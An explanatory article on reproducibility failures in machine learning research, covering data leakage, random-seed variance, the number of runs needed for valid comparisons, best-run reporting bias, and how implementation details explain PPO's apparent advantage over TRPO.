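# Reproducibility failures in machine learning research: seeds, leakage, baselines and checklists

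## What has to hold for a machine learning result to be reproducible

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples, or by trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers call such a program a model. Most machine learning papers propose a new way to build or train models and support it with experiments. Roughly speaking, an experimental result is reproducible if other people who repeat the work come to the same conclusion. Often they do not. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet recount in *Position* (2026) that Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them.

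A paper that introduces a machine learning method usually reports that the method scores higher than a baseline on some benchmark. A benchmark is a public dataset or task with an agreed way of scoring, and a baseline is the existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat. Getting from the idea to the published score takes about six steps, and the claim can fail at any of them.

### From "A beats B" to a printed number

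Suppose A and B both sort photographs into ten classes. The researchers split their photographs into three sets. They train the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test data back to measure the final result. The danger is leakage, a false link between inputs and target created by how someone collected, split or processed the data. Leakage makes measured performance better than performance in real use.

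Next they choose the hyperparameters, the settings that must be in place before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They try a limited number of settings, usually on one split of the data into training and validation sets, and keep the best. This approximates the ideal, which is to pick the settings with the lowest expected error over many possible splits. They can easily end up searching hard for A's best settings while leaving B on its defaults.

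A neural network starts training with random initial weights and sees the training examples in random order. The random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, fixes both. A run is one complete training with one seed and one set of hyperparameters. If two methods are compared using a single run of each, one may win because its seed was lucky. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) includes an extreme case in which sixteen runs of one small network with identical hyperparameters ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

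The next step is to evaluate the trained models on the test data. Researchers bias this evaluation when they check test scores during development and keep the saved version of the model that scores best. Hicsonmez and colleagues list this practice among the reasons why even a paper with public code can be wrong. It is less clear how much repeated checks distort results. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in which entrants could repeatedly check their scores against one held-out set, while a second set, used once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

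The comparison itself comes next, and it means little if B is outdated, badly tuned or not the strongest method available. The report comes last, and authors can mislead readers by printing only their best run or by leaving out details that another team would need. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of such omissions in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. Another team has to look for splits that give comparable results if the exact data splits are missing, repeat the hyperparameter search if the experimental setup is missing, and guess what the algorithm was if there is no code or pseudocode.

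### How large the gap has to be

Chance affects several of these steps, so a reader needs to know whether A's lead is larger than chance alone would produce. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary by chance on five tasks from image recognition, language and biology. For each source of variation in training, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. Results varied most with which examples happened to be in the data. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. Hyperparameter search, which they repeated 20 times per search method, added on average about as much as the initial weights.

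Here σ is the standard deviation of one score when a researcher redraws everything that chance could affect. If methods A and B have the same σ and each gets k independent repetitions, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of at least 1.645 × √(2σ²/k). That is about 2.3σ with one repetition each and about 1.0σ with five. The average published improvement on these benchmarks was close to 2σ, so a single run of each method cannot establish an improvement of that size.

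In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, judging from a single run of each method produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements that mattered. Averaging 50 repetitions but still requiring a gap of 2σ cut false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of those improvements, because the threshold didn't shrink as the averages became more precise. A better rule was to count how often method A beat method B over paired repetitions, and to accept A only if that share was reliably above one half and plausibly above three quarters. This rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the improvements.

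There is a catch in the word "independent". Researchers usually search for hyperparameters once and then vary only the seed, so their runs share whatever was odd about that one search. If V is the variance of a single score under these conditions and ρ the correlation between runs, the variance of the average over k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. The 2021 study found that varying only the initial weights, which was common practice at the time, never gave more precision than about two full repetitions, even with up to a hundred runs.

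Claims that one method matches another have the same problem, because failing to find a difference in two or three runs is weak evidence that none exists. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) distinguishes noise from the test items, which a larger test set reduces, from noise between training runs, which only more runs reduce. The noise between runs can easily be larger. In one language-model project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison in which two methods, with two runs each, scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods differed by less than 0.01. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if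 the methods were exactly equal.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning differs because it has no fixed dataset to split. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule that chooses its actions is called the policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. A standard task is *Half Cheetah*, from Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments, in which a flat, two-legged robot learns to run. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and outputs six torques between −1 and 1, one for each movable joint. The reward is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. At five metres per second with every joint at full torque, a step gives a reward of 5 − 0.6 = 4.4, and an episode of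 1,000 such steps, or 50 simulated seconds, gives 4,400. Researchers compare methods by this total. The robot starts each episode in a slightly different random position, so even a finished policy's score varies. During training, the effect of chance can build up because the policy's actions produce the data it learns from next, so two runs that diverge early then learn from different data.

### Rerun, reproduction and reimplementation

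Checks of a paper differ in how much they redo. A rerun uses the authors' code and data. A reproduction is an independent attempt to reach the paper's conclusions from its documentation, with or without the authors' code. If the checkers write new code from the paper, the reproduction is a reimplementation.

Researchers do not use these terms, or any others, consistently. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on reproducibility, all published since 2017, into eight categories according to their main concern.

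| Topic | Question behind it | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Can the original authors get their results again from their own code and data? | 12.9% |
| Reproducibility | Can another team get the results from the original code and data? | 16.8% |
| Replicability | Can another team get the same or compatible results with different code, different data or both? | 15.8% |
| Adaptability | Does the original code give similar results on new data? | 4.0% |
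| Model selection | How can one reliably decide which of several models is better? | 19.8% |
| Label and data quality | Does the labelling process give consistent labels with few errors? | 4.0% |
| Incentives | What encourages or discourages rigorous work? | 13.9% |
| Maintainability | Do the results survive as people, code and data change over time? | 12.9% |

The largest group, model selection, does not involve repeating anyone's work. Authors who do mean repetition use conflicting labels. When a team writes new code from a paper and runs it on the same public dataset, Raff and colleagues call this replicability, while Desai and colleagues call it independent reproducibility. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research (2020)*, the report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls a result that holds up under this test "robust", and uses "replicable" for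 a result that holds up when the same analysis is run on different data. Some authors use "reproducibility" to mean what others call "replicability", and vice versa. Desai and colleagues cite a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, replicability and reproducibility apart.

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators, following the original documentation, draw the same conclusions, even if their numbers differ. Coakley and colleagues still use this definition in 2026. Suppose the original experiment found that one network reads handwritten digits better than another. If a second team's program gives every test image the same label as before, the outcome is reproducible. If the labels differ but the same analysis, such as a comparison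 of error rates, still shows that the same network performs better, the analysis is reproducible. If the team uses a different measure and the same network still performs better, the interpretation is reproducible. Gundersen sees little if any value in a second person merely rerunning the same program on the same hardware.

That judgement seems too harsh in practice, since a failed rerun reveals missing files or a number that nobody can explain. But a successful rerun provides little evidence that the claim is true.

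### A false result can rerun perfectly

Suppose a paper reports that a new model detects high blood pressure from patient records with 95% accuracy, against 83% for an older method. Another researcher reruns the shared code with the same data and seeds and gets exactly the same numbers. However, the records include a column for blood-pressure drugs, which only the new model uses. Doctors prescribe those drugs after a diagnosis, so the column gives away the answer for diagnosed patients and is useless for the undiagnosed people the model is meant to find. The rerun repeats this leakage, which *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with the same column.

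Suppose that without the column, the new model drops to 85%, while the older model, which never used it, stays at 83%. The older model ran with its default learning rate, and a day of tuning would have raised its score to 86%. Anyone who reruns the shared code will still get 85% and 83%, because the code includes the untuned baseline.

A fixed seed can hide a fluke in the same way. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten image-recognition networks with ten seeds each on six datasets. The ranking of the networks changed greatly from seed to seed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was much steadier on CIFAR100, a harder set of photographs in a hundred classes. A paper that ranked the networks on MNIST using one seed would get the same result when rerun with that seed, but its conclusion would probably change with another. Researchers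 can't tell whether a ranking is stable without training the networks several times with different seeds.

Reimplementation is a stronger check, but it catches an error only if the second team does the faulty step differently. A team that follows the paper faithfully, including its use of the drug column, will reach the same wrong conclusion, and the result is then reproducible by Gundersen's definition. Gundersen accepts this, arguing that a reproduction increases trust in what an experiment found, while only new and different experiments increase belief in the underlying hypothesis. Conversely, a sound result may not produce exactly the same numbers when rerun because a software library or graphics processor has changed.

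### Why machine learning is prone to this

Part of the explanation is what the field rewards. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)*, the justification for a new algorithm largely depends on its outperforming the state of the art on a relevant benchmark, so a good idea with a losing score is hard to justify. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* counters that anyone who thinks progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. Careful comparison also takes a lot of computing. In the 2021 variance study, a hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours with a fresh hyperparameter search each time, against 21 hours with a single search. Many leading results depend on computing resources that most researchers cannot get, as *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible (2026)* notes, so few people can check them.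 Researchers also have many choices to make, and these can affect a result even when no one cheats. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, collected 41 design decisions from the literature that can lead to a false conclusion, from the choice of baseline to the order of the training batches. If a researcher repeats an experiment ten times, with small changes that make no real difference, the best of the ten scores will on average lie about 1.5σ above the mean, which is three quarters of the average published improvement.

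## How random seeds decide comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data, so the seed affects both the initial weights and the examples the network learns from. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares these two sources of variation to nature and nurture.

Suppose two Half Cheetah runs differ only in their seeds. In one, early random movements happen to push the robot forward. The algorithm makes those movements more likely, so the next batch of data contains more forward motion. In the other, the robot mostly twitches on the spot, and the next batch contains more twitching. Each run learns from the data it generates, so there is no shared training set to pull the two back towards each other.

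Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far apart such runs end up. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, and later added two more algorithms on 48 of those tasks. They measured spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the range of possible scores. The spread never exceeded 5% in their supervised experiments. On the 21 tasks that all four reinforcement learning algorithms could learn to some degree, it averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for the least variable of the four. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

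### Where the randomness comes from

A single seed usually controls several sources of randomness at once. To separate them, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a version of deep Q-learning in which they could switch five sources of randomness on or off individually. Deep Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to. For each source, they trained five networks on the Atari game *Breakout* for 20 million steps, with everything else identical. The spread below is the standard deviation of the five final scores as a percentage of their mean.

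| Source of chance | What differs between runs | Spread of final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The network's random starting point | 43.6% |
| Environment | When the game repeats the last action instead of the chosen one | 37.7% |
| Exploration | Which random actions the agent tries | 16.9% |
| Graphics processor | Tiny differences in nominally identical arithmetic | 12.4% |
| Minibatch sampling | Which stored experiences each update uses | 6.7% |
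| None | Nothing | 0% |

The graphics processor row is the most instructive. The processor's operations can give very slightly different results each time, which would not happen with infinitely precise arithmetic. For tens of thousands of steps, these differences have no visible effect on play. Eventually one changes an action, which changes the data and then the weights, and by the end of training the scores differ by an eighth of their mean. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

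The table does not reliably rank the sources, though. With five runs per source, the difference in variance between initial weights and the graphics processor was significant at the 10% level, but the difference between initial weights and exploration was not significant. The environment group also played a harder game, and its low mean score (29, against 109 to 147 for the others) inflates its percentage. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each run by its best saved network instead of its last, the figure for minibatch sampling rose from 6.7% to 21.5%, largely because of one outlier.

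With every source under control, all five runs produced identical networks. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) achieved the same in a robotics simulator. Five PPO runs with the same seed each trained a simulated drone to hover with a return of exactly 18.43, while five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. Such control is useful for finding bugs, but comparing the algorithm with another requires the variation between seeds, which repeated runs with one seed don't show.

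### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on Half Cheetah with the same hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the variation inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

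Those numbers are averages over the whole learning curve, not a test of the final scores. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper's main figure shows only one of them. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading split can happen, but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often runs of the same algorithm appear to differ significantly. They began with two sets of five Half Cheetah runs, both from the same code for an algorithm called DDPG, that differed "significantly" with p = 0.031. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how often a test showed a significant difference. At the 5% level, this should happen 5% of the time. With five runs per group, it happened somewhat more often with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have unequal variances,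 and about 10% of the time with a test based on bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs.

A false alarm rate of 5 to 10% is tolerable for a single comparison, but much less so in a field where many groups try many variants on many tasks and mostly publish the variants that win.

Few papers of the period had enough runs to do better. Of seven prominent papers listed by Henderson and colleagues, four used three or five runs and one used between three and nine. The other two reported only their best runs, five in one case and two or three in the other. More recently, the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) calls 5 to 20 runs standard practice, though this is an impression rather than a count of papers. Some recent work still uses fewer. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to invent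 reinforcement learning algorithms, re-evaluated several of these algorithms with three seeds each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score across runs, the same for both methods, and let d be the true gap between their means divided by σ. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows for either method being better, requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting dσ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

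n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. When n is small, the rule gives one or two runs too few, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same few runs. The last column below allows for this.

| True gap (d) | Runs per method for 80% power, by the rule | Chance that five runs per method detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 16 | 29% |
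| 1.5 | 8 | 55% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 79% |

Five runs per method are just about enough to detect a gap of two standard deviations, while three would detect it less than half the time.

Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on Half Cheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The second variant was ahead by 1,382 points, almost 40%, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that, if the true gap was that large, a one-sided test would have a 51% chance of missing it with five runs per variant and a 19% chance with ten. With ten runs of each, the test gave p = 0.0037. The gap is about 1.17 standard deviations, so the two-sided rule gives twelve runs per variant.

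Small samples also exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. With five runs per method, the measured gap has to be at least 1.46 times the measured standard deviation to count as significant. If the true gap is 1.0 standard deviation, every significant comparison will overstate it by at least 46%, measured in standard deviations. Published improvements will therefore tend to shrink when someone repeats the work, even if the method is better and everyone was honest.

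Planning the number of runs from a small pilot is also risky. An estimate of σ from five runs is a little too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, that error would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per method when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most papers use for the final result. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with eight tasks, the first three runs on each of two tasks happened to agree closely and gave narrow confidence intervals, which the next 17 runs contradicted.

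All of this assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and often they don't. Tanaka and Mahmood tested the scores from their 100-run experiments and found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases. Some tasks produce two clusters, one of runs that learned and one of runs that didn't. *RLDISCOVER* reports this on *MountainCar*, where a run either solves the task with a score of around −130 or fails with exactly −200. One algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, but −144.9 over ten, eight of which succeeded. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten sets of three seeds will contain at least two failures.

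Scores like these raise the question of what share of runs learn the task at all, which takes many more runs to answer. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in a simulated grid world. It reports that detecting a 10-point difference in the percentage of runs that learn requires 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference requires 369.

### What happens when authors report the best run

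Two of the seven papers in Henderson and colleagues' list reported only their top runs. The resulting bias is easy to calculate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n runs lies on average this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. Any of the n runs can be the best, which explains the factor n, and the other n − 1 all have to fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Averaging the best three of ten is hardly better, with a bias of 1.07.

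Suppose methods A and B are identical. If researchers report the best of five runs for A and the average of five for B, A will lead by 1.16 standard deviations on average. If they run B only once, A will score higher five times out of six, since each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest.

The bonus is also larger for erratic methods, because it grows with the spread of scores. With the standard deviations from the DDPG example, reporting the best of five runs would add about 1,560 points to the noisier variant and 1,150 to the steadier one. It would also hide almost all outright failures, since an algorithm that fails in 30% of its runs has only a 0.2% chance of failing in all five.

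Choosing the best saved network within a run has a similar effect. In the Breakout experiment, the group of runs with different initial weights averaged 108.6 at the end of training, but 131.2 using each run's best saved network.

The remedy is to select first and then measure again with new seeds. RLDISCOVER did this after its search had picked the best of many candidate algorithms on each of nine tasks. The new scores were lower than the scores used for selection on seven tasks and higher on two, and the paper reports the new ones.

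### Getting more out of a few runs

Many benchmarks contain dozens of tasks, and researchers have to summarize the results in one or two numbers. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much those numbers depend on luck. Their main case was Atari 100k, in which an algorithm gets 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 Atari games. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human player. Most papers trained each algorithm three or five times per game, averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages.

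Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. The medians were also biased. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

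The algorithm OTR had a higher reported median than another algorithm, DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be the better of the two. A third algorithm, CURL, also appeared to beat DER, but its reported scores were maximums from during training, whereas DER's score came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, its result was far above CURL's published one, and they found strong evidence that DER is superior.

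"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 9, the mean is 1.5, almost entirely because of the 9. The median is 0.35 and would stay the same if the 0.9 became 5. The interquartile mean is 0.45, the average of the middle four scores. It excludes extreme scores but still uses half the data, so it varies less than the median and can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

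Any such number should come with an interval, which Agarwal and colleagues compute with a stratified bootstrap. For each game separately, the bootstrap draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the interquartile mean from the new set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the Atari experiments, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues had warned against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were looking at one task at a time, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores.

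A performance profile shows differences between algorithms that a single summary score leaves out. For every score τ, it plots the share of runs that scored above τ. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first is better at every level, but the curves usually cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, IQN's curve is above Rainbow's at scores higher than twice the human score and below it at lower scores.

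The last measure, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. It doesn't measure the size of the gain, so a 1% gain on every task can look the same as a 100% gain. But it is a good check on claims that one algorithm is better than another. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests how well agents cope with new levels, several published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70%, and one had 40 to 50%. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to beat.

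The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the runs, which matter to anyone who needs an algorithm to work every time. Tanaka and Mahmood add that a confidence interval does not describe how much runs differ, because it shrinks as researchers add runs while the spread between runs stays the same. They suggest plotting every run and highlighting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

### Can small laboratories afford this?

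The obvious objection to all these recommendations is that they require too much computing time. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games under the standard protocol take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. If journals and conferences required 50 runs per game, only a handful of companies could publish.

In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on fourteen small classic tasks, about 334,000 times per combination, so that they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then checked how often bootstrap intervals from smaller samples contained the true values. When all tasks counted equally, the intervals became trustworthy only with between 50 and 100 runs per algorithm and task. They estimate that this would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing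 than the one, three or five runs used in many highly cited papers.

This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding that about ten runs are enough, but the two groups used different criteria. Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right simultaneously, and they used the ordinary mean so that bad runs would count. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm at a time with statistics that limit the influence of extreme runs. Ten runs may therefore be enough for a typical score across many games, but not for a full ranking that takes failures into account.

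The replies to the objection also differ. Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to report intervals for the results of the runs they can afford, and to claim no more than the intervals allow, rather than asking everyone for more runs. Jordan and colleagues think that benchmark scores should stop being the sole evidence for an idea, and that a small laboratory can instead run controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which can be designed for any budget. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, about 35% contained such experiments, while 91% of the empirical papers compared performance.

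More runs do take more compute, but a laboratory that can run only five still has to make a weaker claim or choose tasks that need less compute. The first few extra runs help most. In the CRAX benchmark, the average confidence interval with five seeds was about a quarter as wide as with two, and going beyond five brought only small gains on most tasks. The benchmark uses ten seeds.

Sharing individual runs also helps. Agarwal and colleagues published all of theirs, so others can compare a new method with 100 existing runs of a baseline. Comparing five new runs with those 100 gives a standard error of σ√(1/5 + 1/100), about the same as nine or ten new runs of each method would. This works only if the new experiment matches the old one in everything except the method, and Henderson and colleagues found that different codebases for the same algorithm can produce very different scores.

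## How implementation details change what an algorithm achieves

A paper usually describes a reinforcement learning algorithm in a page or two of equations and pseudocode. The program that produced the scores is much longer and includes many choices that don't appear in the paper. Henderson and colleagues took three public codebases for TRPO and three for DDPG, kept most other factors constant, and used each codebase to train five agents for two million steps. The table gives mean scores and standard errors on Half Cheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling.

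| Algorithm | Codebase | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Schulman, 2015 | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | Duan, 2016 | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | Gu, 2016 | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | Duan, 2016 | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

The best and worst TRPO scores on Half Cheetah differ by 1,734 points, about six standard errors, so luck with seeds does not plausibly explain the gap. The 2017 code scored highest on Hopper, so it is not simply broken.

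The choice of codebase can also determine the result of a comparison between algorithms. PPO, from the same 2017 library, scored 2,201 ± 323 on Half Cheetah. It beat the 2015 version of TRPO by 262 points, which is within the noise, but scored more than ten times as high as the 2017 version.

### TRPO, PPO and the clipped objective

TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) both alternate between collecting data and improving the policy. The current policy acts for a few thousand steps. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in the same situation, and adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. But the data come from the old policy, so the estimates become unreliable if the new policy differs too much from it.

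TRPO deals with this by limiting the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler rule. PPO maximizes

L(θ) = E[ min( rₜ(θ) Âₜ, clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E is the average over the collected steps, and Âₜ is the estimated advantage of the action at step t. The ratio rₜ(θ) is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a hyperparameter, often 0.2.

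Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and the advantage is +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a term of 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 would give an unclipped term of 3.0, but the clipped term stays at 2.4. The objective uses the smaller of the two, so raising the probability past 0.12 does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −2 and the probability rises to 0.15, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4, so the objective uses −3.0 and penalizes the full increase.

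Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. PPO also beat TRPO on most of the tasks, and many researchers credited clipping for its performance.

### Where PPO's lead came from

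*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine additions in the OpenAI Baselines code for PPO that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked. The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. It normalizes observations, clips both rewards and observations to a fixed range, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training. PPO also trains a second network, the value network, to predict future reward, and the code clips that network's loss in the same way as the policy's. The code also uses a special scheme for the initial weights, tanh activations between layers, and a cap on gradient size.

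Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute to test every combination of only four of these details: value clipping, reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate. For each of the 16 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents. The highest scores required all four details except value clipping.

They then tested each of the two algorithms with and without the additions, training at least 80 agents for each score below. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional one with arms and legs.

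| Update rule | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO scores 501, 470 and 220 points higher. Without the additions, PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO on Walker2d and 99 and 88 points higher on the other two tasks. Averaged over both algorithms, the additions raise the score by 408, 397 and 288 points, while switching from TRPO's update rule to PPO's changes it by 93, 73 and −68.

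These numbers support the paper's main conclusion, that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the additions. Its further claim that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the additions were the same seems too strong. On Humanoid with additions, the 95% interval is 785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1,083 for TRPO. The update rule matters there, but which algorithm does better varies by task. The comparison also favours TRPO a little, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions and included a new one, a KL limit that changes during training, while PPO used the standard combination from Baselines.

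Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, which is well below full PPO on the first task, slightly below on the second and about equal on the third. The discrepancy with the score of −0.39 in the original paper probably comes from the settings. Schulman and colleagues removed the clipping and left the other hyperparameters unchanged, while Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without clipping separately and ended up with policy learning rates at most a fifth of those for PPO. The smaller steps probably kept the new policy close to the old one, which is the purpose of clipping.

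Clipping also limits policy changes less than the formula suggests. Every update starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so all ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the optimizer. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit of 1 + ε, with or without the additions.

### 250,000 agents and 37 details

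Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied many more choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* On-policy algorithms, such as TRPO and PPO, learn mainly from data that the current policy has just collected. They wrote a single program with more than 50 configurable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks: the four above and Ant, a four-legged robot.

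They sorted the choices into eight groups, drew random combinations within one group at a time, and left everything else at settings known to work. They varied the choices in a group together because choices interact. For example, a larger batch may need a different learning rate, and would look harmful if the learning rate stayed fixed. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other choices in the group.

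"What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?" recommends using PPO's clipped objective, always normalizing observations, keeping the policy and value networks separate, and starting tuning from a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.0003. It also recommends making the initial weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on what the robot observes. Papers rarely mention this choice, but it raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Value clipping, which the official PPO code includes, made results worse.

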